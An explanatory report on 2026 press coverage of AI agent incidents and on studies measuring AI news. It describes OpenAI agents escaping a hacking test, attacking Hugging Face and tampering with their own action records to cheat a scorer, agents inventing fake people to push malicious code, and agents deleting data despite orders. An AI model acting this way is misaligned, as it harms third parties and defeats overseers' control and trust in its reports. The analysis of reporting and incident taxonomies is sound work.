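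Fortune's coverage shows how much a headline can differ from its article. On 21 July, Fortune published Kahn and Forlini (2026), *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, with a headline that included the models' purpose, "in order to cheat on an evaluation". The next day's headline, for Nolan (2026), *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, was less informative, but the article itself is the best of the early ones. It explains that OpenAI had deliberately turned off the limits, that the models were not pursuing a goal of their own choosing, and that reward hacking is a kind of misalignment but not the worst kind.

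### Did the models go rogue?

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, thinks the models never strayed from their assignment. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, adding that it cheated. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor whom Nolan interviewed, agreed that the models had kept to the assignment.

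The later findings support part of this. The attack grew out of the test, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer so that they would pass. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the outside investigation, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, even though they put great effort into tampering with the records of their own actions.

But "asked to do something, and it did it" is too simple. OpenAI had asked for attacks on designated pieces of software, and one agent noted this limit in its reasoning: "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF". That agent paused, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". They would have had nothing to refuse if attacking Hugging Face had simply been the assignment. Some agents sacrificed their own chances of passing to gather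 information for the group, which is very different from doing the task. And the agent with the spreadsheet in May had not been asked to hack anything.

Forlini points out that OpenAI's report did not include the prompt its researchers gave the agents. Without the exact wording, outsiders cannot tell how clearly OpenAI ruled out attacks on other companies, which helps Woodward's case a little.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended. He did not claim that the models had developed malicious goals, and said that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task. The published facts closely match his description, but few headline readers will know that he means "rogue" in this limited sense. His definition also covers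 the imaginary agent that deleted a database because it confused two names, which was a reliability failure. So even when "rogue" is accurate in Hobbhahn's sense, readers can't tell from the word which kind of failure occurred.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, rejects the whole framing of scheming or cheating machines. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Khlaaf argued that OpenAI built agents that could hack, put them in an insecure environment without monitoring, gave them an impossible task and then "act[ed] surprised". On this view, the framing is convenient for OpenAI because it makes the company look less responsible and its products look more powerful.

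OpenAI's own account supports much of Khlaaf's case. The company concedes that it did not apply its usual protections to the test and that it should have acted on earlier signals. The strongest evidence is an experiment it ran afterwards. It repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, and found that they could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. So OpenAI's choices affected how often agents tried to break out, as well as whether they succeeded.

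Some of Khlaaf's details are less certain. The impossible tasks seem to have been an accident, since Wijk and colleagues say the makers of ExploitGym did not intend them. There was also some monitoring, and although it was not the right kind, it raised an alert in June. That arguably makes OpenAI look worse, because people had a warning and let the run continue. It is still disputed how weak the isolation was. OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox and that the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor who spoke to Scientific American before the full reports came out, thought the test was "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored".

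Khlaaf also objects that METR's investigators speculated about intent from the agents' messages and reasoning without seeing system logs. The investigators acknowledge several limits. OpenAI set the dates they could study, could remove non-public information from their report, and excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation. They also relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and describe that AI as often unreliable. As a result, the most detailed independent account of the incident is almost entirely about the agents rather than the company's precautions. A journalist who relied on it alone would miss the containment failure, through no fault of the investigators.

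Whether the agents had "intent" matters less than the dispute suggests, because agents can be misaligned without having a mind. Khlaaf can be right that OpenAI neglected basic engineering, and Hobbhahn can also be right that the agents did something OpenAI had not wanted and that training had failed to prevent. OpenAI's list of repairs addresses both problems by including stronger isolation and monitoring as well as new training that rewards agents for stopping when a task is broken.

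### "Rogue again"

On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an incident of its own. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking challenge that it ran 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several fake people to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

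As in the Hugging Face case, agents used unintended means to reach a set goal, but the containment problem was different. AISI stresses that no agent escaped from its sandbox, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It had also switched off the developers' filters, had no live monitoring designed for the test, and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. But agents also misbehaved in runs with working instructions, so the faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation.

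Many of the headlines presented it as a sequel. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* used "again" even though the article itself says that nothing broke out. The security expert Schneier (2026) did much the same in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, despite having a better term, "genie behavior", for systems that fulfill a request in a way nobody wanted. V2 Radio's *UK experts sound alarm after AI caught trying to trick human* (2026) made the episode sound like fraud and linked to a story headed "OpenAI admits its models went rogue". A Reuters report, which The News ran as *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents*, had a sober headline but referred to "a series of new breaches", although the most serious attempts had failed.

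Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* kept close to the institute's wording. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, departed furthest from it, writing that it was the institute "who accidentally attacked other companies". That description restores the role of the people who set up the test, but it leaves out the most worrying part, which is that an agent turned to deception without anyone telling it to.

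Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, complained to Scientific American that people were lumping together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment. Anthropic and Meta, which had disclosed similar incidents, had connected their tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so deliberately. Martin thought the incidents shared a human failure: "You just don't test without monitoring."

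## Do newsletters and explainers keep the types apart?

In 2026, some newsletters and explainers were better than the first news reports at telling readers which kind of failure had occurred, as one would expect, since they usually come out later and have more space. Others explained the word "rogue" at length but left the type of failure unclear, and several writers who rejected the word merged the types in a different way.

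### One magazine, two articles

Scientific American's first article on the Hugging Face break-in reported that OpenAI's agent "went rogue", "ran amok" and "freed itself from confinement". It also included a diagnosis from Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, who said the episode "shows the problem of misspecified goals" and that the model "wasn't malicious". Readers learn that the agent was in a security test and tried to hack another company, but not that its goal was to pass the test. Without that fact, Torr's comment is hard to follow, and "ran amok" is the explanation most people will remember.

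Scientific American's later explainer opened by questioning the word "rogue". "Was this really running amok? No," Alan Woodward said in it, rejecting a phrase from the magazine's earlier story. Unlike that story, the explainer included the goal and the reduced safeguards, and treated the agent's behaviour, its isolation and OpenAI's monitoring as separate problems. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, said OpenAI should probably have completely isolated the test environment. Stephen Casper was surprised that OpenAI had only just added monitoring that looks at an agent's whole sequence of actions. Checking each step alone can miss a break-in made up of steps that look harmless individually.

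The explainer never uses the term "misalignment", but a careful reader could work out that the agent had used methods OpenAI did not intend and that OpenAI had failed to contain it. OpenAI's first statement already contained both facts that the earlier article left out, so extra time does not explain why the explainer was better.

### Explaining "rogue" to different readers

Tom's Guide's *AI gone wild*, by Amanda Caswell, is for people who use AI but do not follow the research. It calls the failure "specification gaming", a near-synonym of reward hacking. Caswell compares the agent to a navigation app that is told to reach the airport as fast as possible and plots a route through a playground. The comparison shows well why harm does not require malice. But a navigation app does not know that playgrounds are off limits, whereas the written reasoning of some of OpenAI's agents showed signs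 that they knew better. Under Shah and colleagues' test, that difference makes the agent's behavior misalignment rather than a mistake like the app's.

Caswell then tells readers they "can sleep easy" because such incidents usually happen inside controlled test environments, and because everyday AI tools have human approval for risky actions, restricted access and kill switches. This is strange reassurance in an article about an agent that had left its test environment. It also fits badly with the PocketOS case, in which an agent in a commercial coding tool deleted a live database in nine seconds, too fast for a kill switch to help much.

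*Rogue AI aren't science fiction anymore*, an August 2026 edition of The Verge's weekly newsletter The Stepback, both merges and separates the types. Its writer, Robert Hart, opens with the OpenAI agent that "went rogue", then covers incidents at Anthropic, Meta, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Chinese developer Moonshot. Hart later calls many of the breaches "pretty mundane" because they came from lowered safeguards and insecure test environments. Hart writes that others involved deception or goals pursued in unintended ways, which are harder problems of alignment and control.

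The distinction is useful, but Hart applies it to whole incidents, as though each had only one cause. The Hugging Face break-in had both, which Hart does not mention. The newsletter's clearest case of misalignment is in a list of links at the end. A man in Australia asked an agent to book a popular gym class, and the agent hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's place. Hart presents this as light relief, but it is good evidence that misalignment also occurs outside laboratory tests.

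Hart is more direct than Caswell about who could have prevented the breaches. In the newsletter, Hart blames AI companies and the outside testers they rely on, and criticises the Trump administration for making its testing framework voluntary. Nick Moës, who runs the nonprofit The Future Society, told Hart that restaurants take health and safety more seriously.

Specialist newsletters can go further because their readers will put up with more detail. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, accepts that the incident was an infrastructure failure but argues that the misalignment matters more. Mowshowitz cites AI Security Institute figures from other tests, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat 7.8 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6 percent. At least half the time, Sol noticed the constraint it was breaking.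 With two earlier OpenAI models, the most common form of cheating was to attack a system other than the target. One badly built sandbox cannot explain a tendency that recurs across models and tests, so these results strongly support the view that training was part of the problem.

The newsletter is hard for newcomers to follow. Mowshowitz calls the unreleased model "Galaxy" and its talent for hacking "The Juice", and quotes dozens of social media posts. Jeffrey Ladish's jargon-free summary for outsiders explains the models' purpose but, like Reuters, omits the reduced safeguards. Close reading also depends on accurate documents. Mowshowitz thought the models stole the solutions in case a correct answer was marked wrong, but Wijk and colleagues later found that the models did so mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

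| | Names the type of failure? | Separates cause from outcome? | Who could have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific American, first article | Yes, through Torr | Barely, since it omits the goal | Does not say |
| Scientific American, later explainer | Describes it without the term | Yes | OpenAI |
| Tom's Guide | Yes | Yes, but implies the agent could not know better | Developers, in general terms |
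| The Stepback | Yes, but not for each incident | Partly | Companies, outside testers and government |
| Mowshowitz | Yes | Yes | OpenAI, though nobody yet knows how to fix the training |

These comparisons are only illustrative. CNTI's *AI Literacy & Communication* notes that news reports are one of the main ways adults learn about new technologies, but that does not show how many people read a long newsletter and how many see only a headline. Finding out whether Mowshowitz or Caswell is more typical would require both a content study of AI newsletters and an audience study.

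Knowing the field or writing for a lay audience does not determine a writer's choice of words either. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose newsletter requires "no technical background", headed its update on OpenAI "New Revelations About Rogue AI Agents". A PBS explainer reported that hundreds of agents "conspired". A column reprinted by DT Next, an Indian newspaper, said that "no humans were involved at all". No humans were involved in the decision to attack Hugging Face, but people had chosen the test, reduced the safeguards and left the agents running.

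Willison (2026) and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an explainer from the education company DeepLearning.AI, both used the phrase "accidental cyberattack". It is a good short label because "accidental" rules out misuse and "cyberattack" describes what happened to the victim. But it doesn't distinguish agents that blundered from agents that knowingly broke a limit, and neither does Zwetsloot and Dafoe's "accident" category.

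### The sceptical version

Some commentators reject "rogue" but replace it with a single explanation of their own, blaming every such event on careless engineers or a marketing department. The best point in favour of this view is Karl Bode's, in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, that stories about rogue AI play down what people did. Bode quotes Ars Technica's report that OpenAI "deliberately disabled guardrails", the fact that Reuters and DW had left out. Like Khlaaf, Bode also thinks OpenAI benefits from the rogue story as both marketing and an excuse.

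But Bode then argues that whenever software escapes and does damage, whether it is a virus or an AI agent, the cause is someone being malicious, reckless or stupid. Unlike a virus, which does what its writer wants, OpenAI's agents did something their developer did not want. Bode's own expert, Loughborough University professor Oli Buckley, denies that the models had "their own agenda" but says they pursued their objective "further than their operators anticipated", which is close to a definition of misalignment.

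Bode also cites the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which found that the agents took inefficient routes, repeated finished work and produced incoherent commands during the attack. These reliability failures are fair evidence against the idea of a flawless AI, but they have no bearing on whether the agents were using means that OpenAI had intended.

In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton argues against the theory that the incident was marketing. It would be a very odd publicity stunt, Newton argues, because OpenAI took days to notice that its models had attacked a partner, and the police were involved. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, grants that a company might gain something by presenting a security failure as proof of its models' ability, but doubts that the gain is worth it. Newton's more important argument is that AI companies can be responsible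 for their models without fully controlling them.

In September, Bode's *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026) accused the press of telling the public that software had become aware and was about to kill everyone. Much of the essay is about Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee whose warnings had received heavy coverage. Bode describes Coxon's main concern as software that has "gone sentient", but the remarks Bode quotes are about Donald Trump, China and climate change. Merging loss of control with sentience makes the fear easy to dismiss. Hart points out in The Stepback that the researchers who first warned about these risks did not think a machine had to be conscious to cause them.

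In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander first lists the mitigating facts, including the reduced guardrails and a possibly botched test environment, then addresses the objection that the AI was only doing what it was told. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips, and it is also doing what it was told. A language model that has only learned to predict text mostly imitates people, but companies now train models further on tasks such as coding and hacking, and reward them for succeeding. Alexander argues that this training gives a model something like a goal of succeeding, which it can pursue without malice by means nobody wanted.

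Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes a newsletter, is a more careful sceptic than Bode. He explains that a language model only produces text, and that a separate program, called a harness, turns the text into actions. He blames OpenAI's "sloppiness" and concludes that there was no rogue agent, because these systems exist to get round restrictions and hack servers. But he cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had used "increasingly aggressive training methods" and had received warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident". If aggressive training made the models more likely to break limits, then OpenAI was sloppy and its models were misaligned as a result.

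Another incident, from early 2026, shows both kinds of merging at once. An AI agent submitted code to a software project, and when the engineer Scott Shambaugh rejected it, the agent published an article attacking him. In an opinion piece for Fortune (2026), David Krueger grouped this with two other incidents, in which a Meta safety director's agent deleted emails despite orders to stop and a Chinese agent secretly mined cryptocurrency. "Three in three weeks is a pattern," Krueger wrote. The incidents may form a pattern, but they could easily have had different causes.

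Milton Mueller, writing for the Internet Governance Project, went to the opposite extreme. Mueller advised journalists not to accept claims of AI autonomy until they know who set up the agent, what instructions it had and whether a person prompted the attack. These are good questions, because the answers would often separate misuse from misalignment. But Mueller is already confident of the answers, and expects autonomy to disappear once the instructions are public, like a ghost at a séance "when the lights are turned on". Mueller also suspected an experiment connected to Anthropic.

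*When No One Orders It*, an article on the developer site BestHub, supports only part of this. It describes a private operator who ran the agent on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and gave it a written personality with lines such as "Never back down". If that is right, a human did help make the agent belligerent. But "Never back down" is not an order to publish an attack on a named engineer, and the operator mostly left the agent to itself.

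Mueller wants to rename AI safety research "software liability research" and focus on who should pay when a particular product causes harm. People can support liability without denying that agents pursue unintended aims. Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, calls for holding companies liable and for slowing or pausing development.

Ann Dooms, a mathematician at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, criticises humanlike language without reducing everything to one cause. In an article on the university's site, Dooms criticises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose account of three successive "AI civilisations" among OpenAI's agents had gone viral. The account included secret messages, self-sacrifice and a rebirth after near-destruction. Dooms argues that this kind of storytelling protects serious technical blunders from scrutiny and even earns OpenAI admiration.

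Dooms then explains the blunders. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a score and adjusts towards whatever raises the score. If the scoring fails to detect an unwanted action that helps, training will encourage that action. Separately, the isolated environment had weaknesses that let the agents reach one another and the internet. The first problem produces misalignment and the second is a containment failure. Dooms keeps them apart without using either term. Wijk and colleagues also documented the message board and agents that gave up their own chances of passing, so Patel did not invent those details. "Civilisation" adds the idea of a society with a history and draws attention away from the faulty scoring. Dooms makes one mistake, a common one, in attributing "gone rogue" to OpenAI.

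### Advice for reporters

The Associated Press (AP), whose stylebook many newsrooms follow, has advised since 2023 against language that gives AI human characteristics. It also recommends checking company representatives' claims about how powerful their technology is, according to Meir's *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*. The advice is hard to follow on deadline. Inquirer's July 2026 story *AI models' breakout from human control sparks 'told-you-so' moment*, which Newport attributes to the AP, began with an AI system that "breaks free of human control and acts on its own".

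The AP Stylebook's 2026 edition has a new entry on AI agents that asks journalists to explain what the agent is for, according to *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026). That explanation would have improved the early reports that mentioned a "security test" without saying it was a test of hacking.

In September the AP again warned journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". Anika Collier Navaroli quotes the warning in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026), along with the AP's advice to cover a system's function, performance and makers, and the people it might affect. Navaroli compares the OpenAI agents to a child who gets onto a hotel's Wi-Fi because the password is only a surname and a room number. The comparison is funny and shows how weak the security was, but it also gives the child "a ton of motivation",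 which the AP wants reporters not to attribute to software.

This advice mainly helps reporters avoid exaggeration. In the trade-press article *AI needs a new vocabulary*, Davis (2026) likewise argues that humanlike descriptions can inflate the threat. The advice is less useful against the opposite error, presenting misalignment as a glitch. Avoiding "want" may even make that error more likely, because reporters need some way to describe what a system was aiming at. Torr's phrase, "doing what it was optimized to do", is one solution.

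A reporter could follow the AP's advice on wording and write: "OpenAI software gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's servers during a test of its hacking ability." That sentence identifies the builder, the victim and the system's purpose, but it would also be true if an employee had ordered the break-in. A short second sentence would rule that out: "Nobody ordered the attack, which the agents launched in order to beat the test."

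## How common is the merging, and can it be measured?

Researchers have analysed tens of thousands of news articles about AI. The large studies count subjects, tone or kinds of harm, but none counts how often an article leaves readers unable to tell which kind of failure occurred. The results are still useful because they show which risks news outlets cover most, and because several of the researchers use categories that merge different kinds of failure.

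### A count of 36,793 harms

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, come closest to counting kinds of failure. They collected English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the articles that described an effect of AI and to summarise each negative effect in a sentence. This produced 36,793 summaries from 12,385 articles.

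The model then put each summary into one category from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risk and divides the risks into seven domains. To check the model, the researchers labelled 300 summaries by hand. The model scored 0.90 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses.

The table gives the results for the United States, with the kinds of failure that each domain can contain under MIT's definitions.

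| MIT domain | Share of US articles | Kinds of failure it can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 37% | Often none, since a working system can also cost jobs or use energy |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31% | Misuse |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20% | Reliability failure, misalignment |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20% | Reliability failure, misalignment, misuse |
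| Misinformation | 20% | Mostly reliability failure, such as invented facts |
| Privacy and security | 14% | Reliability failure, misuse, containment failure |
| Human-computer interaction | 9% | Any, when people trust a system too much |

The shares add up to about 150 percent because one article can fall into several domains. In the US, 31.1 percent of articles mentioned misuse, the lowest share of the six countries, compared with 38.6 percent in Australia, the highest. Safety, failures and limitations came up in 20.0 percent of US articles.

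In right-leaning US outlets, the figure for misuse was 43.1 percent, but the category covers more than scams and hackers. It includes complaints that governments might use AI to "push a leftist agenda" or that someone wanted to "make AI woke". In left-leaning outlets, it includes concerns that people could use AI to spread far-right conspiracy theories. The right-leaning group is also small, with fewer than 500 articles, about three-quarters of them from Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller. It excludes Forbes, Fortune and Fox Business, which the ratings site that Allaham and colleagues used classes as "right-center".

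The researchers could also download only 17.5 percent of the articles they wanted, mainly because of paywalls and dead links, and only 206 of the articles came from South Africa. The study period ended before the Replit, PocketOS and Hugging Face incidents. Stories from those years about AI escaping human control were largely about forecasts, so the study can't show how reporters cover the real incidents that came later.

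### Two fears in one category

The most important finding is that left-leaning and right-leaning outlets covered different problems within the domain called "AI system safety, failures and limitations". Left-leaning outlets wrote about weak guardrails and poor capability. One summary described ChatGPT as having no real moral compass and relying on "crude guardrails that can be easily broken". Right-leaning outlets wrote about extinction and the loss of human control over civilisation. Because both kinds of story were counted in the same category, the totals alone would suggest that the two groups shared the same worry.

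Allaham and colleagues illustrate this contrast with quotations but do not measure how common it is. Many right-leaning articles may discuss unreliable chatbots, and many left-leaning ones may discuss extinction. The quotations still show that the category can include very different fears.

The definitions make this almost inevitable. The domain includes both misalignment, where AI pursues its own goals against human wishes, and reliability problems, where AI lacks capability or robustness. It also includes opaque decision-making and the welfare of AI systems that might be sentient. Another of its sub-categories, dangerous capabilities, covers all three main types of failure, because it includes mass harm from "malicious human actors, misaligned AI systems, or failure in the AI system".

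Many reliability failures fall under other categories. A chatbot that invents a fact is classed as misinformation, and a face-recognition system that works badly for some groups is classed as discrimination. The 20.0 percent figure therefore misses many reliability failures, and it is also too broad to measure either reliability failures or misalignment.

The repository has a second classification that would have been more useful here. *The AI risk repository* (2024) describes a "causal taxonomy" that records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the system's release. It classifies 1,480 of the 1,725 collected risks this way. For another 136, the source documents did not contain enough information. Those documents were risk classifications whose writers were trying to be systematic, so journalists writing on deadline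 would probably omit these details more often.

### Why these figures do not measure merging

The articles in the six-country study mention about three negative impacts each. A journalist can mention several risks without confusing them, so this count alone doesn't show merging.

Counting domains per article could make careful reporting look like merging. Suppose one article explains in separate paragraphs that a chatbot invented a court ruling, a fraudster cloned a voice and an agent deleted records to silence its alerts. That article would produce three summaries in up to three domains. An article that described all three as "AI going rogue" and gave no details might produce only one summary in one domain, even though it merged them.

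The method also removes much of the evidence of merging. Merging often depends on a headline, a verb or a phrase such as "such incidents", but GPT-4o rewrote each harm in a new sentence before classifying it. A summary of Newsweek's story about Grok's "apology", for example, might well omit the apology. GPT-4o also had to choose exactly one category, which hides any remaining ambiguity, because a sentence that could describe either misuse or misalignment still gets a single label.

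The paper is also unclear about which labels the model had to choose from. According to the main text, Allaham and colleagues gave it the MIT sub-categories, but the prompt in their appendix has a different list of 32 labels. One of these, "safety_risks", covers harm from "the malfunction or misuse of AI technologies". If the model used that list, the labels themselves merged two kinds of failure. The printed definition of "existential_threats" is about unequal access to AI, which looks like a copying mistake.

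The choice of categories can change the results. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), the same team analysed news from 27 countries over the same period, using six categories of its own. These include existential risk, but there is no separate category for misuse. The team first tried grouping similar harms with an algorithm, but found different types of harm in each group. Both studies give information about the subjects of AI news, but neither measures how clearly journalists explain failures.

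### Caution, hype and error

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used two language models to extract the "moral" of news stories from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The sample contained 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 about other subjects. North American stories about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral. The gap shrank to 5.0 points once the researchers controlled for how negative the articles were.

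North American outlets were less negative about AI than about other subjects. Piper and Pearman estimate that an AI story had a 33.1 percent probability of being negative, compared with 40.8 percent for other stories. So a negative story about AI may partly reflect how North American journalists write about news in general.

A moral such as "be careful with AI" fits an invented citation, a voice-cloning scam and a disobedient agent equally well, so these results do not measure merging either. But a study of merging should copy the comparison with other subjects, because reporters may list hacks, software bugs and power cuts together whether or not AI is involved. The problem would then lie with technology news in general.

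João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found the coverage more nuanced and critical than people had assumed. The newspapers reported on power struggles between governments, companies, experts and citizens, and did much more than repeat the industry's promises.

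Magalhães does not think this excuses journalists. The three newspapers tended to present AI's impact as unavoidable even when they were unsure what it would be, and Magalhães argues that this served the interests of big technology companies. The study is about hype and covers only three leading newspapers, so it is weak evidence about how a typical outlet explains an AI failure. Still, all three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or to climate change, and these comparisons could lead readers to quite different conclusions about AI. People usually fear nuclear weapons because someone might choose to use them, while climate change is a side effect that nobody wants.

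Veronica Barassi, a media professor at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, led a team that studied how newspapers discuss AI errors. The team's report, *AI Errors?*, covers 520 articles about errors in systems that profile people, drawn from 15 general-interest newspapers in Germany, France and the United Kingdom. The researchers read the articles closely and did not try to calculate how common each kind of story was.

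Patra's *Reporting AI Errors?* found a good deal of sensationalism in coverage between 2020 and 2022. Journalists were fascinated by the power of AI and wrote about it with awe and fear. They often compared the machine's errors with human ones and asked whether an algorithm could ever understand a person. These themes crowded out deeper discussion of how the errors related to structural injustice and human rights.

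This is useful evidence that a story can be about an error yet tell readers little about its cause. But the study focuses on profiling, so it leaves out most of the misuse and misalignment that journalists might confuse with error. The team also uses "the human error of AI" to cover bias, inaccuracy and unaccountability. That suits its argument that people build their own prejudices into these systems, but it makes the study a poor test of whether reporters distinguish between different problems. Patra adds that research on AI failure, from safety papers to critical scholarship, has no theory of error. Journalists who want a standard vocabulary have therefore had little research to draw on.

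### Databases that inherit the news

Incident databases record events rather than stories about them, but the largest ones depend heavily on news. They are therefore only a partly independent check on press coverage.

The AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, explains that the database gathers news coverage and combines the reports about each event into one entry. Daniel Atherton, one of its editors, told Booth that journalists cover only some incidents and that people submit only some of that coverage. Booth's TIME article then used these entries, themselves drawn from news stories, to describe trends in AI harm.

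A database is also limited by what the reporters knew. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, write that outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an incident, so they had experts infer the likely technical causes from public information. Each label is marked as "known" or "potential", as Sidhu and colleagues describe. This is a sensible precaution, but counting the labels without these marks discards it. No one has applied this scheme, or any of the database's other schemes, to every incident.

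The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is far more automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps:

1. A commercial service collects more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those that seem to describe the same event.
2. Language models decide whether an event involving AI is an incident, meaning that it caused harm, or a hazard, meaning that it could have. They also classify the individual articles, and the most common answer wins.
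3. Another model writes the title, summary and other details from three articles, which it takes from highly ranked outlets.
4. Software adds further articles for up to four days. The OECD warns that it is likely to misclassify later ones as a separate event.

The model writes the summary when the incident enters the monitor, usually while the facts are still coming in. A four-day wait would have been too short for the Hugging Face break-in or the Binance theft, since OpenAI's admission and Binance's account each took five days. Even a perfect summary of the early articles would have been wrong about what happened, so an entry made on the normal schedule could have described the Hugging Face intruder as an unknown criminal, with OpenAI's admission in a separate entry.

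The OECD's definition of an incident covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, so any type of failure can qualify. That is reasonable for a monitor that aims to catch as much as possible, and the OECD says it does not verify the articles. But the entries can mislead readers who treat them as findings about causes.

Researchers have already used such records to study what causes AI incidents. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* used a language model to read news about each incident and judge whether it would still have happened if the AI had had the opposite trait, such as being practical instead of imaginative. Even an engineer with full access to the system would find that hard to judge. A model with only a reporter's account will tend to repeat the reporter's mistakes.

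*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, draws on the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and a third repository, AIAAIC. It records one primary failure for each incident, and acknowledges that its figures therefore show the failure closest to the harm but not the chain of events behind it. For the Grok images of early 2026, for example, a coder would have to record either misuse or a failed safeguard, even though both were involved.

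Trends are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Booth reports that incidents in which malicious people used AI have grown eightfold since 2022, with scams and disinformation prominent among them. Misuse probably has grown a lot, since deepfake tools are now much better and easier to obtain. But *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), published on the database's own blog, notes that the database took in fewer reports in 2022 because of a limitation in data collection. Some of the eightfold rise may therefore come from an artificially low base. Also, a language model sorted the incidents behind Booth's figure, and its makers had not fully validated it.

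Chen and colleagues, business students at George Washington University, used software to group the database's reports by their wording. The groups mostly followed technologies and topics, such as self-driving cars, robots, deepfakes and ChatGPT. Coverage of robots declined after 2018, and stories about generative AI rose sharply in 2023. These groups are a reasonable way to track journalists' interests, but a group of articles about ChatGPT could contain every type of failure.

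The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) has the same limitation on a larger scale. It sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and finds that some themes have gained attention, some have lost it and others fluctuate. It measures shares of coverage, so a theme's share can fall while the number of stories about it rises. A health story might be about a wrong diagnosis, stolen records or a chatbot that encouraged a patient's delusions. An increase in health coverage would not show which of these had become more common.

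### How to count it

A study of merging would have to start with events whose facts are now well established. Coders could then compare each article with what had happened, and with what the public could have known on the day. For every event in every article, they would record:

- which types of failure the headline, the opening and the rest of the text each suggest;
- whether the text rules out the other types, for example by saying that nobody ordered an attack;
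- whether any missing fact was already public;
- whether an article about several events explains them separately or joins them with a word such as "again".

Coders would mark down Reuters' first report on the Hugging Face break-in, for example, for leaving out the reduced safeguards, because that fact was already public. They would be more lenient with the first reports on the Binance theft, because nobody outside the investigation knew how the thieves had got in. They would still mark down The Next Web for its headline about the theft, because it was worded with more certainty than the article.

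Coders would also need to be able to choose several types of failure, or none. Experts disagree about cases such as PocketOS, so requiring one answer would create false precision. If coders who know the facts agree on the type of failure, but coders who have read only the article do not, the article is probably unclear. A survey of ordinary readers would be a better test, because merging is about whether readers can tell the types of failure apart.

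The closest existing resource is the dataset in *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which matches 264,776 English and Chinese news reports to 54,386 incidents, roughly 40 times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database contains. It labels each incident by whether a human or an AI caused the harm and whether the harm was intentional. Intentional harm by a human is roughly misuse, and unintentional harm by an AI is often a reliability failure. Misalignment is harder to classify, because coders would first have to decide whether an AI can intend anything.

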